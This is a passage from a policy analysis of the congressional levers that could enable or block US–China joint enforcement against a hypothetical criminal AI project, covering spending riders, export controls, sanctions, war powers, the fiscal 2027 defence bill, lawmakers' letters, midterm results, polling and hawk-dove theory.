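The exception would help little in the hypothetical case. Even if the science office certified on the day of the discovery, it could not hold its first meeting until day 30 of 42. It could also hardly certify honestly, because the meeting's purpose would be to exchange information with national security implications.

The president could send somebody else. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the rider does not name the Treasury. The rider also does not cover multilateral work, so the science office might attend if the host country had a real part in the talks. But officials tend to read such bans broadly. In 2013 a NASA centre turned Chinese researchers away from an astronomy conference, and Wolf had to write to the agency to say that his ban did not extend that far.

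The ban matters for joint enforcement mainly because Congress could extend it to the Treasury, or to the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, by adding a few words to a spending bill.

Senators can also delay the confirmation of officials who would carry out the deal. In 2021 Ted Cruz held up dozens of State Department nominees to force action against a Russian gas pipeline to Germany. He secured a vote on sanctions, but the measure failed in January 2022. Republicans have since changed Senate rules so that the majority can confirm many nominees at once, which weakens a hold by a single senator. But from January a Democratic majority can leave nominees waiting without using holds.

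Congress can also use travel funds as leverage over officials. The Senate committee's draft of this year's defence bill would limit the Secretary of the Air Force's travel funds until he gives a briefing on one laboratory project (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). Congress could similarly withhold an official's travel funds until it received the minutes of a meeting in Beijing.

### Military contacts and the science agreement

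Much of China's cyber expertise is in its military, the People's Liberation Army, so the Pentagon would probably have to join the talks. Section 1201 of the defence act for fiscal year 2000 limits what the Pentagon may do in them. Congress passed the act in 1999, months after a House committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American nuclear weapon designs.

The section allows meetings but forbids the Secretary of Defense to authorise any contact that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" of the Chinese military to any of twelve subjects. The subjects include surveillance and reconnaissance, military space operations, advanced logistics, classified information, access to Pentagon laboratories, and a catch-all for other advanced capabilities. Search-and-rescue and humanitarian work are exempt. The secretary must certify each year whether any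 contact broke the rule.

These limits would easily allow the military crisis line that the presidents discussed in September, but not a joint cyber operation against the data centre, since planning one would show Chinese officers how American officers get into a network. The secretary could decide that the exposure was appropriate, because the law does not define the word, but he would then have to defend his reading to the armed services committees.

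Civilian scientists once had a broader framework, the science and technology agreement that Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in January 1979. The two governments renewed it roughly every five years. In June 2023 Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the Select Committee, and other House Republicans urged the State Department to let it lapse. The Biden administration extended it twice for six months, let it expire in August 2024, and signed a five-year renewal on 13 December, backdated to August.

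The renewed agreement covers only basic research between government bodies. It excludes critical and emerging technologies, the American government's category for fields such as AI and quantum computing, and adds rules on researchers' safety, openness and equal access to data. American and Chinese scientists therefore cannot use it to develop a method for detecting large training runs. The agreement does not prohibit such work, but officials would have to negotiate separate terms on data, patents and publication in the middle of an emergency. Members of Congress have already publicly opposed the broader version.

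### Sharing intelligence and detection tools

No general law stops a president from giving intelligence to Beijing. From about 1980 the two countries ran listening posts in Xinjiang, in western China, that used American equipment to track Soviet missile tests. The National Security Act requires the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" but gives them no veto. Members who object can press for a rider restricting the sharing in the next intelligence or defence bill.

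After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Congress barred the Pentagon from spending money on bilateral military cooperation with Moscow unless the Secretary of Defense certified certain conditions or waived the ban. In September 2016 the Obama administration agreed with Russia to set up a joint centre for choosing jihadist targets in Syria. The Pentagon would have needed a waiver to take part, but the ceasefire on which the plan depended collapsed within days. The plan is a close parallel to joint AI enforcement with China, because two rivals agreed to act together against a third party that both called dangerous. A waiver provision lets Congress allow such a project while making one named official answer for it.

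Sharing detection tools with China is harder than sharing facts. Software that spots a hidden training run from power use or network traffic may need an export licence, and explaining to a Chinese engineer how it works can count as an export. If the software began as a military or intelligence tool, arms export rules apply, and American policy is to refuse such licences for China. The February 1990 law that suspended nuclear cooperation after Tiananmen also suspended licences for munitions and for police detection equipment. A president can lift those suspensions by reporting to Congress that doing so is in the national interest.

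American nuclear laboratories have shared protective technology with Chinese ones before. From the mid-1990s they worked together on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, and they held a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. The programme stopped after the Cox report, although it dealt with protecting bomb material from theft, not with the weapon designs in dispute.

### Cutting off chips and money

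Stopping chip sales to the group would be the easiest step legally. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports to a named company by putting it on the Entity List, without a vote in Congress. Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November 2026 the department listed Megaspeed, the Singapore data centre company at the centre of the Nvidia scandal, and six other Southeast Asian firms.

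Congress's main power here is disclosure. Under the 2018 act, the chair or ranking member of the relevant committees can obtain licensing records. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a set on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, companies had asked Commerce for permission to ship 3.4 million advanced chips to Chinese buyers over about six months ending in May 2026, and it approved 879,000. Few of the approved chips seem to have shipped. Mast's release shows how a committee chairman can disrupt a president's diplomacy without passing legislation.

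The same records show that the approved buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. This could complicate joint enforcement. Both companies run large cloud businesses, and Beijing would need them to refuse service to the group once American suppliers had cut it off. The listing would not bar American officials from sharing the group's details with them, but a committee could subpoena the correspondence and ask why the government was passing intelligence to companies it had labeled military. Subpoenas work better against American firms than against the executive branch, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute officials who defy them.

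To freeze the group's money, a president would rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows him to block property after declaring a national emergency. A 2015 executive order already covers serious cyberattacks from abroad. The act has an exception for "informational materials", which lawyers for TikTok and its users invoked successfully against Trump's restrictions in 2020. The same exception could arguably cover the weights of a freely downloadable model, the numbers that make it work, but no court has settled the question.

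To end such an emergency against the president's wishes, Congress must pass a law and override his veto. Congress can also impose its own sanctions, which could affect China as well as the intended target. In 2017 it passed sanctions on Russia, by 98–2 in the Senate, and gave itself the right to review any easing before Trump could carry it out. If investigators found that a Chinese firm had sold servers to the group, members could demand mandatory sanctions on the firm just when Washington needed Beijing's help.

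### Using force and paying for it

If the group ignored the pressure, the two governments might disable the data centre. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to end the operation within 60 days, or 90 in some circumstances, unless Congress approves it. Neither requirement would prevent a single strike, and the training run would finish before the 60 days ended. Both houses passed resolutions to end or restrict military action in Yemen in 2019 and against Iran in 2020, and Trump vetoed both.

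A cyberattack on the servers would bring different duties. If the military carried it out, the Pentagon would normally have to notify the armed services committees within 48 hours. If the CIA did so covertly, the president would have to sign a written finding and inform the intelligence committees, or only eight senior members of Congress in exceptional circumstances. Those eight could keep the operation secret for six weeks, but Chinese officials would also know about a joint operation, and the members left out would object that China's security services had been told first.

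Congress has the most control over lasting measures through its power over funding. In early December 2026, negotiators were working on a stopgap law to fund the government from 11 December into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Democrats wanted it to restrict spending on offensive operations against Iran, while allowing self-defence. The same restriction, applied to another country, could stop a strike on the data centre. Stopgap laws also generally prevent agencies from starting new programmes, so officials in the invented case would have to find the money in existing budgets. Those budgets could probably cover an emergency team of a few dozen people but not a permanent joint monitoring centre.

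### The defence bill now before Congress

The annual National Defense Authorization Act sets military policy, and members attach other measures to it because it nearly always passes. The House passed its fiscal 2027 bill 216–212, mostly along party lines, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version from reaching the floor over the Iran war and the growth in spending, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). Negotiators have since been writing a joint version that both houses must pass.

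On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three chip measures to it. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that his was the last approval needed. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, so the details below could still change. The table also includes a January 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. That bill has not become law and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January.

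| Measure | Main effect | Consequence for joint enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales to China of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell and limits Chinese firms' use of them abroad | Complicates it by removing a concession Beijing wants |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track or monitor exported AI chips | Makes hidden projects easier to find |
| Match Act | Tightens limits on chipmaking tools for China and presses allies to follow | Complicates it by adding to Beijing's grievances |
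| Hawley's bill | Bans AI trade with China and joint AI research with Chinese bodies | Would forbid much of the shared technical work |

The three measures in the defence package would restrict what the president can bargain with, but none would prohibit American officials from working with Chinese ones against a third party. The president could no longer offer Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200 that Washington has allowed China to buy case by case. Trump has said he does not want China to have Blackwell chips, so the ban would take away little that he plans to offer. It would matter more to a later president who needed something to offer in return for Beijing's help.

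The length of that ban is uncertain. In July, a summary from its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, put it at 18 months, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Eastland reports at least 18 months in the negotiated version, and Lau and colleagues describe an updated version that would be permanent. Under the bill as summarised in July, Commerce would also have to certify to Congress, before licensing less advanced chips, that the sales would not help unauthorised users gain remote access. A president who promised Beijing more H200s in return for cooperation would need that certification.

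Chip tracking would help most in the hypothetical case. If the group's processors reported their location, American officials could find the data centre without a spy. They would then have to decide whether to tell Beijing how they found it, since a Chinese government that knew how the tracking worked could help its companies defeat it. Industry groups have called the technology untested and possibly infeasible, although Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require some foreign customers to use its own location software.

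Critics of the package think it would damage American influence. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under arms export rules after American firms were said to have helped China's rocket programme. Foreign makers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He expects the same with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. If he is right, an American cut-off alone would stop fewer dangerous projects each year, and Washington would need Beijing's cooperation more. The satellite rules also lasted a long time. Congress did not let the president relax them until the defence act for fiscal 2013, and even then it kept the ban for China.

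Chinese AI models have faced lighter restrictions so far. The defence act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from its systems, and a separate bill would extend such a ban to government devices in general. Neither measure would stop American officials from discussing a dangerous model with Beijing, although their technicians might need an exemption to examine a Chinese model. Hawley's bill goes much further. It would probably apply to the contractors and university laboratories that build the detection tools, though not to the president's own diplomacy.

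The Senate committee's draft shows how readily members write narrower limits. It would ban the use of funds for entertainment projects tied to the Chinese government. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, it would also block cuts to American forces in Korea until the Secretary of Defense certifies to Congress that the cuts serve the national interest. The same draft calls for a strategy for managing crises in the South China Sea, so the committee does accept some need to avoid accidents with China. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

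Trump could veto the package, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks he would have to sign it because he wants the defence money, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). In 2025 the White House helped Nvidia get an earlier bill by Banks removed during the final negotiations, but the Nvidia scandal has made another removal much less likely. Congress still added limits on American investment in Chinese technology in 2025, while the administration was softening its language to protect a trade truce, AP's *Congress would target China with new restrictions in massive defense bill* reported.

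### Could a president ignore these limits?

Supporters of presidential power can argue that little of this would stop a determined president. Courts have long given presidents wide discretion in foreign affairs and usually decline to hear lawsuits by individual members of Congress. Any administration that wants to send its science adviser to Beijing can still rely on the 2011 Justice Department opinion. Prosecutors are not known to have charged anyone under the Antideficiency Act, so the Government Accountability Office's finding against Holdren's staff had no legal consequences.

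In 2014, Obama released five Taliban prisoners from Guantánamo Bay in exchange for an American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. The Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had unlawfully spent nearly $1 million on the exchange. By then the prisoners were already in Qatar, and nobody lost a job over the violation.

But Congress stopped Obama from closing the prison, as he also wanted to do. It barred the use of money to move detainees to the United States and renewed the ban every year. Obama objected that the ban intruded on his constitutional powers but obeyed it, and 41 men were still in the prison when he left office. The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would extend the ban again. The exchange was done in days with a few officials and an aircraft, while closing the prison needed buildings, guards and years of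 funding in public view.

The hypothetical case is closer to the Bergdahl exchange. A president could send Bessent, share a location, list a company and approve one operation within six weeks, and deal with the hearings afterwards. Congress could not pass a law over a veto in that time. Regular joint enforcement is closer to closing the Guantánamo prison. It needs staff, shared equipment and money every year, and Congress can refuse any of these without proving that the president exceeded his powers.

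The constitutional argument is also weaker for regular work than for meetings. The 2011 opinion rested on the president's control of diplomacy, and engineers running a shared detection system are not negotiating anything. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that the president alone decides whether to recognise a foreign government, but declined to endorse unlimited presidential power over foreign relations. Congress has clear authority over exports and spending.

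Private companies would be even more cautious, because wilful breaches of the export laws can bring up to 20 years in prison. A firm that supplied detection software to Beijing would want a licence, not just an assurance from the White House. At present the Commerce Department can usually grant a licence if the president wants it to. Each restriction that Congress moves from regulation into statute makes it harder for him to promise companies that they will not be prosecuted.

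## Counting the support in Congress and among voters

Whether Congress uses its powers to help or stop joint enforcement will depend on how many members want each outcome. Most Republicans and Democrats in Washington share the hawkish view that China is a rival to counter, but a member can hold that view and still want an understanding with Beijing on AI. In September 2026, 46 members of Congress, all Democrats, wrote to the administration asking it to seek such an understanding.

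### How wide the hawkish consensus is

The most quoted measure of the consensus is the House's 365–65 vote on 10 January 2023 to create the Select Committee, which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party. According to VOA, 146 Democrats and every Republican present voted in favour. The 65 opponents were therefore all Democrats, about three in ten of the party's members who voted. Some feared that the committee would feed hostility towards Asian Americans.

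That vote carried little political risk for its supporters, because the committee can investigate but cannot write laws. Chips and Taiwan are better tests, because members who press a president on them are asking him to give up something he could bargain with. In November 2025 the Democrat Chris Coons introduced a Senate resolution on preserving American "primacy in artificial intelligence" and keeping advanced chips from China. Roll Call reported that his co-sponsors included Tom Cotton, who had written the Republican letter to Iran's leaders ten years earlier.

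Members of both parties still supported keeping the US lead in AI at a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*. Senator Jim Banks, the Republican behind one of the chip bills, said that no contest mattered more for America's future than beating China in AI.

Democrats also attacked Trump from the hawkish side when Xi came to Washington on 24 September. At least 19 of the 47 senators in their caucus signed a statement demanding that he deliver more than $15 billion in security assistance to Taiwan, according to Reuters' *US Democrats criticise lavish Trump-Xi summit as lacking substance*. They also criticised him for loosening chip controls. Some Republicans joined the call to release the Taiwan funds. Before Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer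 and his colleagues had urged him in a public letter to refuse any statement opposing Taiwan's independence and to keep security limits on Chinese investment.

Human rights concerns also unite members of both parties. Seven Republican and three Democratic senators asked Trump to press Xi for the release of detained pastors and members of religious minorities, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026).

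Beijing would probably want looser chip controls in return for helping against a criminal group. That demand would narrow the range of agreements that could win approval in the United States, because a senator who supports joint enforcement on its merits might still vote against loosening the controls.

Members of the House Select Committee on China may also oppose a partnership because they distrust the Chinese Communist Party. The committee's *Hearings* lists a May 2026 hearing on "CCP-linked scam networks", although Trump and Xi cite telecom fraud as a field in which their governments cooperate. The hearing's organisers see these networks as something the Party tolerates or profits from. If members came to see a criminal AI project the same way, they would be unlikely to accept China as a partner in shutting it down.

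Still, none of these demands is to stop talking to China. Ten Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee criticised Trump in May for achieving nothing at his Beijing summit, but they opened their statement by saying it was important to maintain dialogue with China. Four months later, two of the ten, Chris Van Hollen and Tammy Duckworth, signed a request for an AI agreement.

### Who has asked for an AI agreement, and against whom

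The first of the September letters went to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Bessent on 18 September. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led it with Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs, and 26 other Democrats signed. They wanted shared standards and red lines, a standing crisis channel and talks between the two countries' researchers. They also wanted the governments to "address proliferation of advanced AI capability to third parties", according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). One signer, Eleanor Holmes Norton, represents Washington, D.C., and has no vote on the House floor. The other 28 made up about 13 percent of House Democrats at the time.

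Van Hollen and 16 other Democratic senators wrote to Trump on 23 September, the day before the summit. They asked him to negotiate a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use the most advanced models, with "technological verification" of whatever the two sides agreed (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development, and compared the task with Washington's verified arms agreements with Moscow (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026). The signers were a little over a third of the Democratic caucus.

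Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, has gone furthest. He first asked three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, to join American laboratories in a commitment to slow down, but they did not reply by his deadline of 22 September. He then wrote again, asking, according to IANS, whether they could disable a system that escaped human control and whether they would accept independent inspections. He told them that their silence strengthened the case for "a binding and enforceable AI treaty between our governments". In the same letters he condemned the companies for helping China's military and for taking part in human rights abuses. He has also asked American intelligence agencies to watch Chinese laboratories more closely, so his treaty would rely on spying as well as inspections.

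IANS reported that members of Congress had examined the idea of such a treaty at a hearing on 23 September. The Select Committee's list includes no hearing on that date, so presumably either another committee held it or Democrats organised it themselves.

Two days after the midterm elections, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat who works on technology policy, argued that talks with Beijing must continue in the next Congress. He said the Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*).

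Republican Senator Steve Daines of Montana defended the September summit. He called the US–China relationship "too big to fail" and thought it important for the two presidents to work together constructively. He also wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI and did not propose an AI agreement.

| Who | What they want from Beijing | Action against third parties |
|---|---|---|
| 29 House Democrats | Red lines, a crisis channel, talks between researchers | A general aim, with no method |
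| 17 Democratic senators | A verified agreement on advanced models, perhaps a mutual pause | None |
| Khanna | A binding treaty with inspections | None |
| Walkinshaw | Continued dialogue | A shared interest in stopping rogue agents |
| Daines | Stable relations | None |

Most of these members are asking for something other than joint enforcement. The senators and Khanna want rules that would bind American and Chinese laboratories. Such rules would be harder to get past Beijing and the American industry than joint raids on criminals, but members who support them won't necessarily support joint enforcement. A member who wants to restrain OpenAI might see an agreement to police everybody else as a way for the two leading powers to avoid restraint themselves.

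The House letter comes closest. "Proliferation" is the usual word for the spread of nuclear weapons, and to "address" it could mean anything from a joint statement to coordinated export controls. On a generous reading, the letter would cover the ladder's third rung, where both governments cut off a group's chips and money.

The senators' comparison with Moscow has a better precedent for joint enforcement than the arms treaties. In August 1977 Soviet officials told the Carter administration that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed it, several governments put pressure on Pretoria, and South Africa abandoned the site. Two rivals stopped a third country's project within weeks, without a treaty or a vote in Congress. But Moscow and Washington had already spent a decade promoting a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons,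 so they agreed on what to prevent.

No Republican signed either letter, though some fear the technology. At a House round table in April, Eli Crane of Arizona asked experts whether the AI race meant "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). That fear could lead a member to support a deal with China or to conclude that America must develop the technology first. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who lobbies for AI safety measures, told the same meeting that inaction on national security risked America's competitive edge. Advocates of caution evidently think that Republicans respond better to the argument about competition.

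### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. They have at least 259 House seats, their largest majority since the 1990 election, and Republicans have at least 173, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Three House races remained open in early December, with one Minnesota district finishing a recount and two Louisiana districts due to hold runoffs on 12 December. Democrats flipped nine Senate seats and will have a 56–44 majority, counting two independents who vote with them, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026).

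The table shows how many Republicans Democrats would need for each kind of vote if every member voted and no Democrat broke ranks.

| Vote | Needed | Democrats | Republicans required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending Senate debate on a bill | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate consent to a treaty | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 259 to 262 | 28 to 31 |

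Democrats alone could neither ratify Khanna's treaty nor forbid a joint operation that Trump wanted. They are closer to forbidding one than one would expect from the vote count, because Republican hawks already want tougher limits on China, and 11 Republican senators might well join Democrats in a law against sharing technology with Beijing. It is much harder to name 11 who would vote for a treaty with Beijing that Khanna had drafted. If Trump proposed a treaty, he could bring Republicans with him, and a combination such as 35 Republicans and 32 Democrats might approve it.

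Analysts in Asia expected the new majority to make Trump's diplomacy harder. Adrian Ang of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thought a Democratic Congress could be more hawkish on China than Trump, according to CNA's *US midterms*. His colleague Drew Thompson stressed that the White House would still lead on foreign policy. Both can be right, since Congress can make an arrangement politically harder even when it cannot prevent it.

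Some of the members who asked for AI talks are in line to chair relevant committees. Meeks expects to chair House Foreign Affairs, which receives the State Department's monthly reports on international agreements. The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) lists Maria Cantwell, who signed the Van Hollen letter, as the likely chair of Senate Commerce and Adam Smith as the likely chair of House Armed Services. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* reported that Zoe Lofgren is in line to chair House Science and has named AI as one of her priorities. She also wants laws that are "more prescriptive" about how agencies spend money. She is responding to Trump's withholding of research funds, but tighter spending rules would also leave officials less room to pay for a joint programme out of existing budgets.

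None of these appointments is official until January. A treaty goes first to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose senior Democrat, Jeanne Shaheen, is leaving the Senate. The chairs of that committee and of the appropriations committees, which write the spending riders, are the most important posts for a formal deal, and none had been announced at the end of November, according to The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress’s Key Committees* (2026).

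Schumer, who is known for demanding chip restrictions, will lead the Senate majority and decide which bills reach the floor. On 1 December he defeated Van Hollen, the organiser of the AI letter, by 38 votes to 12, according to people familiar with the secret ballot who were cited in WPXI's *The Latest*. The contest was mainly about Schumer's long tenure and his handling of Trump, so the result is weak evidence of how many Democrats want an AI deal with China.

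The Select Committee may not survive in its present form. The House created it as a temporary body, and the new majority will decide its future in the rules package it adopts when Congress convenes on 3 January. John Moolenaar, its Republican chairman, asked for renewal on 9 November, citing the AI competition. On 20 November he published a joint investigation, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

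Meeks and others would fold the House China Select Committee's work into the Foreign Affairs Committee, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN's *美眾院明年1月變天！對中特別委員會恐遭裁撤 跨黨派急喊保留抗衡北京* (2026). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee* (2026), Rush Doshi, a former Biden adviser on China, and the consultant Michael Wessel propose that Democrats keep the committee but change its mission. It would look for realistic cooperation with China on problems such as AI, alongside its work on human rights and subsidised exports. They report that Democratic foreign policy groups that once opposed the committee now support keeping it.

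If the committee is renewed, Khanna would probably chair it, which would give the leading supporter of a binding treaty a staff and a hearing room. He would use them to press for rules on laboratories. He has not yet proposed any action against third parties, so it is unclear whether he would pursue that too.

### What the hawks fear

Opponents of joint enforcement argue that China would be the wrong partner for stopping a criminal group with a dangerous model, and they can cite Beijing's record as support. They can hold this view and still agree that such a group is a threat.

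Lawmakers worry most about espionage. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that witnesses at a Select Committee hearing in June said decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing. Other witnesses warned against broad anti-China measures. Representative Ro Khanna accuses Chinese developers of illicit distillation, which means training a model on an American model's answers without permission.

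The hawks can also use Walkinshaw's remark to support their own case. In February 2024 American security agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept hidden access to the networks of American energy and water companies, apparently so they could disrupt them in a crisis. Beijing denied it. If the report was correct, the Party has put hackers into American water systems, even though it may not want rogue AI agents in its own. Showing Chinese officers how to find intruders in a power grid would help them hide their own hackers.

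China's record on past promises is another barrier. Xi told Obama in September 2015 that China would not hack companies to steal their trade secrets. The security firm FireEye recorded a fall in Chinese intrusions, though it had begun before the promise. By late 2018, a senior National Security Agency official said China had broken the promise. Under the 2020 trade deal, China bought less than 60 percent of the American exports it had promised to buy, according to the Peterson Institute for International Economics. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, accused China in September of "breaking nearly every trade promise it has made".

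Supporters of joint enforcement can answer that the 2015 promise seems to have had some effect for a year or two, far longer than the six weeks of a dangerous training run. But hawks would point out that Beijing's incentive to cheat grows with the value of the target. If a group's work interested Chinese intelligence, China might take away its servers and then recruit its members.

The human rights objection is about who would be on the list. Hong Kong's police have offered rewards of HK$1 million for exiled activists, so Beijing already treats as criminals people whom most members of Congress would call dissidents. Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator, led a bipartisan resolution against this kind of repression abroad, but Republican senators blocked it during Xi's visit. If an American administration froze a group's money because of a Chinese tip, the group could turn out to be an exile organisation.

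The last fear is that America would lose its lead in AI. It applies most to the mutual pause that the 17 senators suggested, because journalists and courts could see whether American laboratories had stopped, while a Chinese laboratory working for the security services might carry on in secret. Closing a criminal group's data centre would not slow any American company. In that case, hawks worry more indirectly that Beijing would keep using the partnership to argue for looser chip controls.

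These objections apply most strongly to sharing intelligence and least to parallel action. If the Commerce Department put a group on its Entity List while Beijing separately told Alibaba to stop renting computers to it, neither government would need to reveal its methods or accept the other's list, so a consistent hawk could tolerate the arrangement. But each government would have to discover the group itself and would have no way to check that the other had acted.

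### What voters say

In a Pew Research Center survey of about 3,600 US adults in late March 2025, 77 percent had an unfavourable opinion of China, down from 81 percent a year earlier. The share who considered China an enemy of the United States, rather than a competitor or a partner, had fallen from 42 to 33 percent. A majority chose competitor, and only about one in ten chose partner, the relationship that joint enforcement would require.

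In July 2025, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked a more useful question: should the United States pursue friendly cooperation and engagement with China, or actively work to limit the growth of its power? Of the more than 2,000 adults surveyed, 53 percent chose cooperation, up from 40 percent in 2024. The wording is broad enough to cover soybean trade and student visas, so choosing cooperation did not mean agreeing to share intelligence with the People's Liberation Army.

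The public prefers caution to speed on AI. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American technological leadership, surveyed about 3,100 adults in spring 2025. About 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reported that 64 percent of 2,000 adults thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. That question described a frightening technology and offered safety as the alternative, so the figure probably overstates support for the institute's position.

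All four surveys predate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the September summit and the Nvidia scandal. The attack may have made voters more willing to accept help against rogue agents, and the scandal may have made them less willing to accept it from China. None of the four questions covered the actual choice, which is whether American officials should work with Chinese officials to shut down someone else's AI project. Combining the 53 percent for cooperation with the 80 percent for AI rules would be a mistake, because support for domestic rules doesn't show support for working with other countries.

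Few members of Congress are likely to lose their seats over an AI enforcement deal with China. High prices, the Iran war and corruption drove the November vote, according to The Korea Times. AI was a campaign theme for Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator who won re-election in Georgia, but his targets were American billionaires. In his victory speech, he attacked Silicon Valley's leaders for building bunkers while warning that their own products might cause extinction. Low voter interest lets members support a deal quietly, but it would also let an opponent define the deal for voters in a single advertisement, with the words "shared intelligence with Communist China" and a photograph of Xi.

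### Can a hawk sell it more easily?

Kreps and colleagues found that doves must make larger concessions to senators to get a treaty ratified. Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi argued in "When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?" (1998) that voters learn more from a proposal to cooperate when a hawk makes it, because a dove might have made it whether or not cooperation was a good idea.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose voters think there is a 50 percent chance that Beijing would keep its side of an enforcement deal. Let a be the chance that a leader proposes the deal when Beijing would comply, and b the chance that the leader proposes it when Beijing would cheat. After the proposal, voters should put the chance that Beijing will comply at

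a ÷ (a + b)

| Leader | a | b | Voters' belief that Beijing will comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0.80 | 0.10 | 89 percent |
| Dove | 0.95 | 0.70 | 58 percent |
| Hawk who also wants a trade deal | 0.80 | 0.40 | 67 percent |

A dove's proposal hardly changes voters' views of a deal. A hawk's proposal nearly convinces them that the deal is good, but only while they believe the hawk would have refused a bad one.

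Kenneth Schultz, one of Kreps's co-authors, examined the risk of failure in his 2005 article "The Politics of Risking Peace". A leader who reaches out to a rival does not know whether the rival will respond in kind or take advantage. If the rival takes advantage, voters who already thought the leader was soft will feel they were right. A hawk is less vulnerable to that charge, but a hawk too extreme to want cooperation will never try.

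Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested these ideas in "Hawks, Doves, and Peace" (2019), using survey experiments on Americans. Participants read about a fictional president dealing with China. His reputation as a hawk or a dove and whether he made a conciliatory move were varied at random, so differences in approval can be attributed to the description. Hawks won more approval for conciliation than doves did. Participants had more confidence in the policy when a hawk chose it, and they saw a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. Hawks kept their advantage whether the effort succeeded or failed, as one would expect from Schultz's argument.

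Participants in such experiments are told in a sentence what kind of president they are judging. But Americans have spent more than ten years forming opinions of Trump, and his record on China is too mixed to classify him clearly as a hawk or a dove.

Trump's own party has nonetheless treated him much as the theory predicts. Republican senators blocked Merkley's resolution while Xi was in the country, Daines praised the meeting, and the Republican complaints that Reuters reported were about funds for Taiwan, not the AI dialogue. Republicans would probably not have been so patient if a President Kamala Harris had received Xi with the same honours. Pew's 2025 survey also fits the theory, since opinion on China softened mostly among Republicans, a few months into Trump's second term. The timing suggests that Trump influenced them, but a survey cannot show that he caused the change.

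This protection doesn't seem to cover concessions. Republican committee chairmen have publicly challenged Trump's chip policy. They tolerate talks with Xi but are wary of what Trump might give him, which resembles the third row of the table. Democrats have no partisan reason to be patient, and Wyden accused Trump of "giving away the store to China". Trump could probably win Republican support for a narrow operation against a criminal group if the two countries exchanged nothing else. Tying it to a tariff deal would revive the doubts about his motives.

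He also cannot pass his reputation on to a successor. A Democratic president who inherited the arrangement in 2029 would face Republicans with no reason to hold back criticism of it, and might have to show toughness on other issues to keep the arrangement going.

### How AI companies use the race

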